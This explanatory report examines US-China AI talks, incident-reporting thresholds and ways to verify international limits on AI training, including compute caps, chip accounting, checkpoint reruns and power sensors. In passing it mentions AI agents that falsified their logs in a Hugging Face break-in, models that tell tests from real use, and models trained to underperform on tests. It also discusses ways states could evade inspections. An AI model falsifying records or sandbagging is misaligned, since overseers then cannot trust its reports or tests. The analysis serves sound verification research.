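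Trump and Xi met on 19 November. China's summary promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for the overall relationship, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, but neither leader announced a major breakthrough. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Bessent then described the unwritten understanding on keeping humans involved in military decisions. Public accounts of the meeting do not report that the incident channel had opened or identify who would answer it.

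Even so, Trump's position had changed. In September he told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and two days later he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology exactly where it was. By November he was promising joint rules with China. He may not keep the promise, but it allows American officials to work on the subject.

Both governments have also publicly expressed reservations. Trump said after the September summit that the United States would not slow down or open its technology to China, because it was ahead by at least a year. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, his administration restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips, as Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Beijing's spokesman Guo Jiakun welcomed the dialogue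 with Washington but said the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that the United States and China can agree on. In his view, China trails the United States but is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes both sides reluctant to make concessions. He still sees the dialogue as a way to build confidence. The two presidents could take the subject further at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

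### What a notification threshold needs

Suppose an AI agent built by an American company enters a Chinese port's computers. Before the US government can warn the Chinese government, the company must notice and tell an American official. The official must then recognise it as an event both countries have agreed to report, and know whom to call.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would therefore need domestic reporting rules before they could agree on a threshold, as well as technical staff to run the channel. He suggested that one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said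 that word should quickly reach both leaders if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

The table applies these ideas to two of the 2026 incidents and to a hospital like the one in Chan's example. The experts did not do this themselves, so the entries are inferences from their wording.

| Possible rule | Break-in at Hugging Face, an American company | Breach of the Australian portal | Accidental attack on a Chinese hospital |
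|---|---|---|---|
| Report unauthorised access in either country | Report | No report | Report |
| Report serious physical or economic harm | Doubtful | Doubtful | Report |
| Alert leaders if critical infrastructure is affected | No alert | No alert | Depends on the definition |

A low reporting threshold would give early warning but produce many reports. If ten companies each reported one minor case of unauthorised access a week, the channel would carry 520 reports a year, and officials might stop reading them closely. A threshold based on harm would reduce the number, but it would miss an AI agent that had entered a power station's systems and not yet done anything. The two governments could use both thresholds, sending routine reports to technical staff and serious ones to political leaders.

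Sisson also distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. An incident channel suits accidents better, since an attacker would not want to report its own attack. An attacker might even use the channel to pass off a deliberate intrusion as an accident, so the receiving government would want evidence, such as the instructions given to the agent and a record of what it did. In the Hugging Face case the agents falsified their logs, so a record from the company's own systems might not be enough.

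Any evidence good enough to convince a rival could also reveal how the model works or how the company found the fault. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. Even the first notification could therefore risk exposing secrets, long before anyone proposed inspections.

### From incident reports to outside monitoring

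A government learns from reports about past events that the other side chose to disclose. Monitoring would also cover activity that has caused no trouble so far, such as a large training run. Accepting monitoring differs politically from sending reports, because the state gives up some of its choice over what to reveal.

Amodei proposed to the Security Council that countries start with small agreements they could all accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify one another's promises, and a global alert system would follow. The United States and China have started with the alerts, which are easier because they involve no inspectors. But when one government sends no alert, the other cannot tell whether nothing has happened or an incident has gone unreported.

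Several governments want to lead the next stage through different forums. In July China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States in December, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to conclude an AI safety pact at the group's Manchester summit in November 2027. The Greek site Enikos, citing Politico, reports that few people know what form the pact would take and that it would need American and Chinese approval. An official familiar with the plan compared it to a "coalition of the willing". Such a coalition could agree on standards for incident reports among its members but could not monitor the United States or China.

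The United States and China could agree to monitoring in stages. They might begin by declaring their largest data centres to each other, or by letting each other's experts watch a safety test of a model that is already public. Neither government has offered to do either. Chan considers a grand bargain or an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### The case against AI arms control

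Trump objects that the leading country has the most to lose. "Whoever wins SI wins," he said in November, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). If AI brings decisive military and economic advantages, a country that slows down may permanently lose its lead.

Supporters of an agreement reply that the outcome depends on whether the rival slows down too. Trump's lower estimate of the American lead is 12 months. Assuming both countries develop AI at the same pace, that lead would fall to six months if the United States alone stopped for six months, but would stay at 12 if both stopped. If China secretly carried on and inspectors discovered this after two months, the United States could resume work with a lead of ten months. This calculation overstates the case for a joint pause, because a follower can use the time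 to copy or steal what the leader has already done, but it does show that quick detection protects most of the lead. Sharing incident reports would not require anyone to slow down. Chan suggests that Trump is comfortable with the talks because he is confident in America's lead.

China has a similar objection. After the three-way summit with Russia in Shenzhen, Global Times called nuclear arms talks among the three countries unfair and unrealistic because China has far fewer warheads. Chinese officials could say the same about a cap on AI development that left the United States permanently ahead. Monitoring without a cap would avoid this problem, but it could still show the United States exactly how far China lagged behind it.

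Many American sceptics expect China to cheat. They can point to the Soviet Union, which joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a huge secret programme to make biological weapons. The alleged smuggling of advanced chips into China is a weaker example, because it would break American export law, not a promise by Beijing.

Critics of this argument answer that the convention had no inspections, whereas the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles did, and the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it. The inspections ended in 2001, and in 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile. These critics see distrust as a reason to demand checks. The sceptics are still right that the checks must work, and nobody has yet tried them on a government determined to hide a training run.

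Another objection is that AI is a general technology. A missile has one purpose and inspectors can count it, but the same AI model may help a chemist, a bank and a hacker. Supporters reply that nuclear physics is general too, and that international inspectors track uranium and plutonium rather than trying to supervise the whole field. An AI agreement could likewise track the chips and electricity that large training runs need. This approach works only as long as dangerous models need large amounts of both, and it does little about harmful uses of models that are already public.

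Finally, a global regulator might abuse its power. Trump's attacks on "globalist" rules express one form of this fear. Pakistan, a founding member of the Chinese-led organisation, expressed another when it told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Delangue's worry about a few companies and countries controlling AI also applies here, since rich companies can meet heavy testing requirements most easily.

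The usual reply is that an international body can monitor countries without having authority over them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency report to a board of 35 states. They cannot arrest anyone or shut down a reactor, and any UN sanctions have to pass the Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto. Countries such as Pakistan could also ask for something in return, as non-nuclear states did in 1968, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology. But even inspections with limited authority could be used for spying. In the 1990s American intelligence services used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government, and Chinese officials would have good reason to raise that case before admitting anyone to a data centre.

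## Deciding what to monitor: software, models, training runs or chips

A government that agreed to "monitoring AI software" would still have to say what inspectors may look at. At an AI company, that could be the source code, the model weights, the training data, a training run in progress, test results, customers' use of the finished model, the researchers' work, or the chips. The table compares these options using rough ratings, which assume that the company or its government may want to cheat.

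| Object | What it reveals | How easy it is to copy or hide | How intrusive the check is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Training methods | Very easy | High, since the methods are trade secrets |
| Model weights | A model that inspectors can test | Easy, since they fit on a few drives | Very high, since a leaked copy gives away the product |
| Training data | What the model may have learned | Easy | High, since the data may include private or classified records |
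| Training run | The scale of a model before it is finished | Hard for a large run, easier for a small one | Moderate or high, depending on how much inspectors see |
| Test results | Some of what the model can do | Easy to select or falsify | Moderate |
| Deployed use | What people do with the model | Easy once copies leave the developer | High for customers |
| Research | Methods that may make later training cheaper | Very easy, since people carry ideas in their heads | Very high for researchers |
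| Chips | How much training is possible | Hard in large numbers | Low, if inspectors only count them |

Source code is sensitive but contains little information about the scale of training. The same program can train a tiny model or a record-breaking one, depending on a few settings, so an inspector could read every line and still not know whether the company had broken a limit. A model's weights are more useful, but nobody can tell what it can do by reading billions of numbers, so inspectors would have to run the model and test it.

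Most harm would occur when models are deployed, but to monitor their use, an inspector would have to know about every running copy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and then watching that data centre closely, so even a plan to monitor use would depend on monitoring hardware.

### Why most recent proposals start with chips

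A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. MIRI considers software much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, and would therefore control the hardware first. Nvidia designs most AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, has about 90% of the market for making the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Two or three companies dominate production of the fast memory that the chips also need.

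MIRI's full draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, adds that most AI chips are made with a process that probably only two or three plants support. Inspectors could follow new chips from those plants to the data centres. They could tell AI chips from phone chips by their large memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices, the main operation in AI. But China is developing its own supply chain, so governments may not be able to rely on these few plants for long.

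Counting chips also exposes fewer secrets than reading code. But a count shows only what a state could train, and finding out what the chips are doing is much harder.

Compute is at least related to what a model can do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. As long as leading developers need more chips for each generation of models, a government that knows where the chips are will know where to look for the next generation.

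### The thresholds in MIRI's draft

MIRI's draft sets three thresholds for training and one for hardware. A developer planning a training run above 10²² FLOP would have to report it in advance and let inspectors review all the code and data under supervision. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal.

A stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to *post-training*, which is further training after a model's main run. The draft counts any new training of a model older than the agreement as post-training. Without this limit, developers could keep improving the 50 to 100 models that had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025.

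The hardware rule would cover any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would have to keep such clusters in declared facilities open to monitoring. Few individuals own that much hardware, although a well-funded university laboratory might.

At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would reach the 10²² FLOP threshold in about 18 days. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, but chips spend part of a training run waiting for data, so the 16 chips together perform 16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4, or 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. Dividing 10²² by that rate gives about 1.56 million seconds. The table repeats the calculation for the other thresholds and for larger clusters, without accounting for the efficiency lost in very large clusters.

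| Training compute | Rule above this amount | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Report and get approval | 18 days | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| 10²³ FLOP | No post-training | 6 months | 3 days | 42 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | No training | 5 years | 29 days | 7 hours |

The owner of the largest unmonitored cluster could therefore pass the reporting threshold in weeks but would need years to reach the threshold above which training is banned. MIRI's own estimates are shorter: 7.3 days and two years. They assume 50% utilisation and a less precise number format in which an H100 runs about twice as fast.

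The limit on post-training is the easiest to break. Sixteen chips would reach it in six months at the slower rate, or in about ten weeks on MIRI's assumptions, without ever being monitored. A large data centre could pass the threshold for banned training within a working day, so monthly visits would come far too late, and inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing at the time.

### How better algorithms weaken a threshold

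The threshold stays the same while developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor *g* each year, training a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today will take 10²⁴ / *g*ᵗ FLOP after *t* years. The table shows how long 16 H100s would then take to train it, again at 40% utilisation.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
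|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5 years | 20 months | 7 months | 2 months |
| 6 times | 5 years | 10 months | 7 weeks | 8 days |
| 16 times | 5 years | 4 months | 7 days | 11 hours |

At the slowest of these rates, the compute needed to train such a model would fall below 10²² FLOP in a little over four years, and a developer could then train it without reporting it to anyone. At the fastest rate, it would fall below that level in 20 months.

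Anson Ho and others estimated the threefold figure in 2024, using models from 2012 to 2023. The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), in which Ho, Denain and colleagues combined 38 tests into one scale of ability. They assumed that a model's score *C* depends on its training compute *F* as *C* = *k* log *F* + *b*, where *b* stands for the quality of the methods. They estimated *k* at 0.168 from three families of Llama models, each trained with one set of methods. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given score fell each year by a factor of e raised to the power 0.297/0.168, or about 6. But *k* differed so much between the families that the plausible range ran from no reduction to a factor of 50.

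MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest rate in the table. It used models from 2023 to 2025 to track the least compute any model had needed to reach each level of ability. The median trend was a 16-fold reduction per year, and a weighted average gave 60-fold. The paper forecast a reduction of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would fall between 2 and 200.

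Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews such estimates and finds none of them very reliable, because public data on training compute are scarce, some trend lines are based on a handful of models, and developers may tune models to do well on tests. Its best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

Small training runs may benefit much less from algorithmic progress than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares older and newer methods at different scales and finds that the biggest improvements save more compute in larger runs. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten years of progress may have cut the compute needed only 20-fold, or about 26% a year, whereas earlier work estimated 22,000-fold. If that pattern holds, the right-hand side of the table is too pessimistic, because it applies the savings of large runs to much smaller ones. But Epoch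 AI notes that the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, far below any of the draft's thresholds.

Epoch AI also thinks much of the measured progress comes from better data, including data produced by other models. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the performance of the larger model it learned from, with 3% of the compute. A developer with a strong model to distill could therefore do much more below a compute threshold than one starting from scratch.

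The draft has some margin because MIRI set the ban below the scale at which it expects danger with current algorithms. Nobody knows where the danger begins, but suppose it were at 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would become dangerous after about six years if efficiency tripled each year, or after about two and a half years if it rose 16-fold each year.

Governments could keep lowering the thresholds, but even at the threefold rate, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. An H100 has only 3 to 10 times the capacity of most home computers, so within about four or five years inspectors would have to monitor ordinary people's computers. MIRI considers that undesirable and perhaps impossible.

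Its alternative is to restrict research that makes training more efficient, though it admits such restrictions are controversial and usually a bad idea. MIRI also worries about sudden jumps in efficiency. The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, according to the 2024 estimate.

Enforcing such a restriction means monitoring people. Article IX of *If Anyone Builds It* lists interviews with researchers, auditors placed inside some organisations, and checks on the employment and whereabouts of people who used to work on restricted topics. MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, which makes monitoring them manageable but no less intrusive. A government that prefers counting chips because it doesn't intrude on people or their secrets should expect to have to decide within a few years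 whether to monitor people too.

The need might come later than the table suggests. All the estimates describe a period when developers used more compute every year. If the most valuable new methods work only at large scale, a cap on training would also slow their discovery. Nobody has tested this, and Epoch AI considers the evidence weak.

### Running models, splitting training and sharing weights

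Developers can also improve a model after training by letting it do more computation on each question. A training threshold does not count this computation. MIRI concedes that controls on running models would be more invasive, and would rather stop training before anyone has a model that is dangerous to run. Limits on training will not be enough if states sign an agreement after such a model exists.

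Allowing people to keep using existing models also complicates enforcement. A commenter on a LessWrong post, *Is a pause enforceable new paper out*, notes that inspectors could not treat a busy data centre as suspicious if ordinary use remained legal. The commenter also suggests that, whatever the limit, some training runs would be too small for governments to police.

A developer might also spread one large run across many small clusters. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training, in which a developer links several clusters, from decentralised training, in which volunteers contribute hardware. Both make a run harder to detect and shut down. A single cluster of 16 H100s would take five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, while a hundred such clusters would take 18 days if they worked together perfectly. Real networks would be slower because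 the clusters have to keep exchanging updates.

The draft already treated chips that work together as one cluster, wherever they are. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) found that this would be hard to enforce, because the owner of each small cluster could deny any link to the others. MIRI therefore added a limit on memory, so that a cluster needs monitoring if it exceeds 16 H100s in either computing capacity or memory. The paper estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of cheating and requires five times as many sites, which gives technicians and neighbours more chances to notice. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* also concludes that rules must account for this kind of evasion. The cluster limit remains useful, but it can no longer depend on serious training happening only in huge buildings.

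Limits on chips or new training do not control model weights that are already free to download. Once a developer has published weights, anyone may have a copy, and no government can recall them all. MIRI's draft would let people keep using these models and forbid only large modifications. Smaller changes would stay legal, including some that remove a model's safeguards, because removing them can take very little compute.

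### An earlier proposal for a global cap

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP before MIRI's draft did, but would have applied it more widely. It would prohibit possessing or using a model above the cap, as well as developing one. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with public weights, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so under this treaty everyone who had downloaded it would have to delete it.

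Miotti's lower threshold was 10²¹ FLOP, a tenth of MIRI's. A single H100 would reach it in about a month at 40% utilisation. Above that level, each state would regulate its own developers and require safeguards, whereas under MIRI's draft foreign inspectors would approve each run. Miotti set no maximum size for an unmonitored cluster. States would report large concentrations of hardware and negotiate an inspection agency later. His version would require less international administration at the start but would cover far more people.

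The two documents also count operations differently. Miotti defined a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, but developers now do most AI training in 16-bit or smaller formats, so a literal reading would miss much of the computation. The later draft avoids this by counting either the total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

The same cap also allows much more capable models now than it did in 2023. If efficiency has tripled each year, 10²⁴ FLOP in 2026 achieves about what 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP did in 2023. According to MIRI, GPT-4 was the first model to use more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A cap meant to rule out anything like GPT-4 in 2023 might therefore allow a model of similar ability today. Miotti foresaw this and wanted states to review the cap at least once a year. His proposal also let them add national rules based on other criteria, such as test scores or dangerous abilities.

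### Limiting abilities instead of compute

Governments care about what a model can do, and compute is only a rough guide to that. MIRI's drafters would prefer to limit abilities directly, but they say nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A rule based on tests therefore can't apply until the model is at least partly trained, and by then someone may be able to steal it.

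*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies three difficulties with testing a rival's model. Inspectors must know that they have the right model, both sides must keep their secrets, and the tests must work. Better engineering could help with the first two. Making the tests work is harder, because a test may miss an ability that the model has, and some models can now tell a test from real use. A developer trying to stay under a limit could also train a model to answer badly on purpose.

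If a treaty relied on a single combined score, like the one Ho and colleagues built, it could miss the one ability that matters. Some Claude models, for example, did better at coding than their overall scores predicted. The score may be more useful as a warning that compute thresholds are out of date. In simulations, the method usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months. But it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the cases where none had occurred, so a treaty body would need other evidence before acting.

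A more ambitious rule would let developers proceed only with an approved *safety case*, a documented argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The rule could cover deployment as well as training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats this as a possible ideal but analyses compute thresholds instead, because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to say what a good safety case would contain. The United States and China would also have to accept the same safety case and then confirm that the developer kept to its conditions, which might mean monitoring every running copy of the system.

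States can combine these approaches. The European Union already uses compute to decide which developers must test their models and report incidents. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors could halt an approved training run if the model showed worrying abilities, and test results would help officials decide when to change the thresholds. The draft also allows exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

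A first agreement could work the same way on a smaller scale, using compute to select which training runs to examine and test results to determine whether they can continue. Governments would have to agree in advance which results stop a run, because a developer that has spent billions of dollars on a nearly finished model will have a strong incentive to dispute the test afterwards.

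## Verifying what is done with AI chips, and finding undeclared ones

Inspectors who check a limit on training compute must confirm that a state's declared chips are being used as their owners say, and must find any chips the state has not declared.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, distinguishes four ways to cheat. A company can describe a job falsely, or describe a forbidden job honestly and hope nobody notices. It can also run an extra job on declared chips without mentioning it, or use chips in a secret data centre. A cheating state needs only one of these to work, so it will pick the one inspectors are worst at detecting. If they would catch 95% of false descriptions but only 20% of secret data centres, the state will build the data centre and face a 20% risk of being caught.

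Baker and colleagues' methods are meant for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. MIRI's draft agreement sets much lower limits, which 1,000 H100s could exceed within a month. A check precise enough for those projects may therefore be too coarse for MIRI's limits.

### Checking a declared data centre

So far, the procedure for verifying a declared site exists only in proposals. Suppose State A has a data centre with 10,000 H100s and wants to show State B that it is keeping to the limit. It declares the site, the number of chips and each workload, meaning the computation the chips are running at a given time. Governments may not want to reveal where their data centres are, but *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. The United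 Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that self-reporting does not replace outside verification.

Inspectors then visit the site, count the chips and check their serial numbers. They seal the server cabinets so that opening one leaves a visible trace, and they install cameras to show whether anyone removes chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart think such inspections could begin immediately if states granted access. Inspectors could also compare the building with its plans during construction to check for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does at nuclear sites.

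Servers around the world might eventually be able to estimate a chip's location by sending it a message and timing its reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. This works only if nobody can extract the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies, because a computer elsewhere could use that key to impersonate the chip.

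State A also keeps a log. During a training run, it regularly saves a *checkpoint*, a snapshot of the model's weights, and keeps the code and data used between checkpoints. For a finished model, it records users' prompts and the model's answers. State A then computes a hash of each record, as armies would for recordings of drone attacks, and gives State B only the hashes. This commits State A to its records before it knows which ones the inspectors will ask about.

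The inspectors choose random segments of the training run, each from one checkpoint to the next. For each segment, State A supplies the starting checkpoint, the code and the data. The inspectors confirm that these match the hashes, rerun the segment on computers that both sides trust, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. If State A had been training a different model, the declared code and data should not produce the declared checkpoint. How to do this without exposing the model must be negotiated separately.

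The amount of computation the inspectors need depends on the length of the segments. A 30-day run with a checkpoint every ten minutes has 4,320 segments. To rerun 300 of them, the inspectors would need an equally large cluster for 50 hours, or about 7% of the original computation. With a checkpoint every minute, rerunning 300 segments would take five hours, but State A would have to store ten times as many checkpoints.

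### How many segments to check

If a fraction *f* of the segments is false, one random check misses the cheating with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* checks all miss it with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. As with the records of drone attacks, if 1% of the segments are false, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. If only 0.1% are false, inspectors need about 3,000 checks for the same confidence.

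*If you can't trust then verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the rule in reverse. If *n* random checks find nothing wrong, inspectors can be 95% sure that less than 3/*n* of the records are false. The post points out that the number of checks does not depend on the size of the data centre. But the same percentage of false records can mean far more hidden computation at a larger site. The table shows how much computation a site with 100,000 H100s could hide, assuming that false records correspond to chips secretly doing something else at 40% of their peak speed.

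| Share of records that are false | Checks needed for 95% confidence | Chips hidden | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 1,000 | 29 days |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 100 | 10 months |
| 0.03% | 10,000 | 30 | 2.6 years |

At such a site, 300 checks would therefore not reliably stop a state from exceeding MIRI's limit within a month. Ten thousand checks are realistic for a finished model, because each one reruns a single answer. Checking training that many times would take much more computation, because each check reruns work that occupied the whole cluster.

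The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise every false segment they draw and that a fair number of segments are false. If a forger falsified only a few segments, random checks would probably miss them all, so Baker and colleagues would also run automatic tests that take little compute on every segment.

### Why an honest rerun can give a different result

Computers round numbers, and the result of a sum can depend on when they round. For example, a computer that keeps only three digits rounds 100.4 to 100, so if it adds 0.4 to 100 twice, the total stays at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then rounds 100.8 to 101. An AI chip adds many numbers in parallel, and the order in which it combines them can vary between runs. Different kinds of chip may also round differently.

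Results can also vary for other reasons when a company runs a finished model. The software often chooses words partly at random, so the company has to save the number used to start the random choices. In some large models, the parts of the network that process a request depend on which other requests arrive at the same time, so the inspectors would have to rerun the whole batch.

The differences are usually tiny, but a rerun of honestly declared training could still fail an exact comparison of hashes. Inspectors could accept any result within a set margin of the declared one, but a cheater might hide small changes within that margin. Making the margin too narrow would cause false alarms. Differences can also grow during training, because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. Rerunning the training in short segments limits this growth, since every rerun begins from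 a saved checkpoint.

Companies can make computations exactly repeatable, though Nvidia-style chips run faster when the order of operations can vary. When companies run a finished model, they can convert its weights to whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order. Google trained its first Gemini model on chips of its own design, using what it called fully deterministic infrastructure. In some training experiments, the random variation was small compared with the signs of cheating, so statistical comparison may be good enough.

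Even a perfect match does not prove that State A carried out the whole training run as described. A forger might assemble a record from parts that can each be reproduced but were never part of a single run. Baker and colleagues suggest making the starting weights and the order of the training data verifiably random, which would leave a forger much less freedom. Inspectors could also test whether a checkpoint has memorised the data it most recently trained on, as genuine ones tend to do. Researchers have tested these defences only to a limited extent. A random data order also cannot be fixed in advance when the model generates its own data during training, as in some forms of reinforcement learning.

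### Accounting for every chip-hour

Reruns cannot reveal a workload that State A left out of its log. To find one, inspectors would compare the declared work with the total time the chips were available. State A's 10,000 H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the declared workloads account for 6.5 million of them, the other 700,000 would be enough for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% of peak speed.

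State A could also exaggerate how long its declared work took. If it claimed that its training ran at only 35% of peak speed when it really ran at 40%, it could hide an eighth of the chip-hours, or 900,000. Speeds vary from below 1% to around 90% of the peak, depending on the workload, hardware and software, so a low figure is not suspicious in itself. Inspectors could assume that State A ran its software about as efficiently as possible, but an honest company with less efficient software would then be unable to account for all its chip-hours.

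Power sensors could reduce the uncertainty, because training a model and running one draw current in different patterns. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) cites recordings from Nvidia H200 chips in which training was hidden inside work declared as running a model. Researchers can use such recordings to test detectors on deliberate deception. Scher and Thiergart expect that classifying workloads from power alone will be difficult when a state is trying to mislead inspectors. They think it might be feasible if inspectors could look at the code temporarily and learn what each honest workload looks like.

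### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues group the methods into six layers. In principle, each layer could verify compliance by itself, for both declared and hidden chips.

| Layer | Evidence | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Chips that their owner, designer and manufacturer cannot secretly alter |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips or servers | Readable traffic, devices that both sides trust, and a way to interpret the samples |
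| Physical sensors and reruns | Power readings compared with the declared work | Good models of power use, and trusted computers for the reruns |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from employees | People who know about a breach and are willing to report it |
| Interviews | Inconsistent answers or accidental disclosures | Accomplices who cannot all lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted communications and hacking | Capable agencies, and evidence that other states will believe |

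Security features in the chips would give the most detailed view, but they are the hardest to trust. China and the United States would each worry about secret functions if they had to rely on chips designed in the other country. The features also have a poor record. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of the relevant technologies. Engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

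Separate devices avoid this problem because they can be simple and both sides can examine them. One such device, a network tap, copies some of the data passing along a cable. Tapping the links between individual chips would be difficult because data flow there at around a terabyte a second, through proprietary parts that manufacturers would have to redesign. Taps between servers are easier to fit but miss whatever happens inside each server. Even these taps would fill a one-terabyte drive about every ten seconds if they recorded everything, so they would have to sample the data.

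Methods that rely on people are the simplest to introduce. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for one of its Gemini models. A secret project might involve far fewer, and automation could reduce the number further. But people can also expose attempts to defeat the technical checks, because someone has to tamper with the sensors or design the hidden flaw.

Using several layers of verification helps only if they fail for different reasons. If each layer has an even chance of missing a violation, three independent layers will all miss it one time in eight, and six will all miss it one time in 64. But if a single weakness defeats all six, they will still miss it half the time. Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely independent", but some are clearly connected. Network taps and physical sensors both need trusted computers to analyse the results, and a small,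 loyal team could defeat both interviews and whistleblower programmes. Together, the layers therefore protect better than one would, but probably less well than if they were fully independent.

### Other ways to design the checks

Scher and Thiergart organise their report around what a treaty would need to establish: where the chips are, whether they are carrying out a large training run, and whether a test of a model is genuine. They are more willing than Baker and colleagues to use physical access instead of technology that isn't finished. They also worry more about small sites, because several clusters of about 5,000 chips could share a training run.

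One proposal would limit what the chips can do, so that inspectors would have less to work out and would not need to read any code. Engineers would connect perhaps 128 chips closely to one another but allow very little data in or out of the group. A link limited to one megabyte a second could carry more than 100,000 words of text each second, which is plenty for answering users. But a full set of updates for a model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, would take about 39 hours to cross it. Ordinary training across groups exchanges updates constantly, so the limit would make it extremely slow. Newer training methods exchange updates less often and in smaller pieces, so the limit would need a wide margin and regular review.

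Naci Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, tries to avoid needing a chip that both sides trust. A passive splitter would copy the light signals in a data centre's fibre-optic cables, and each side would process its copy on its own equipment. State B's device could send out only hashes, which State A would check before they left. Inspectors would later choose records for examination in a sealed room. Cankaya wants the equipment to fit existing data centres, cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and be ready for use within months. He also wants it to identify every use of a model, which is far more ambitious than counting chip-hours.

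*If you can't trust then verify* explains that Cankaya designed this mainly for finished models, where each prompt leads to a separate answer. Training is harder to audit because every computer in the cluster may depend on every other. The post suggests that training methods that use separate "islands" of chips might help, because inspectors could rerun one island alone. But these methods also make it easier to spread a secret training run across several sites.

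Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* describes another combination, in which data centres contain simple verification devices and a jointly verified data centre analyses the results. It also predicts severe political difficulties for detailed rules on mobile AI devices such as weapons, which is another reason to doubt that weapons are the easiest area for states to practise verification.

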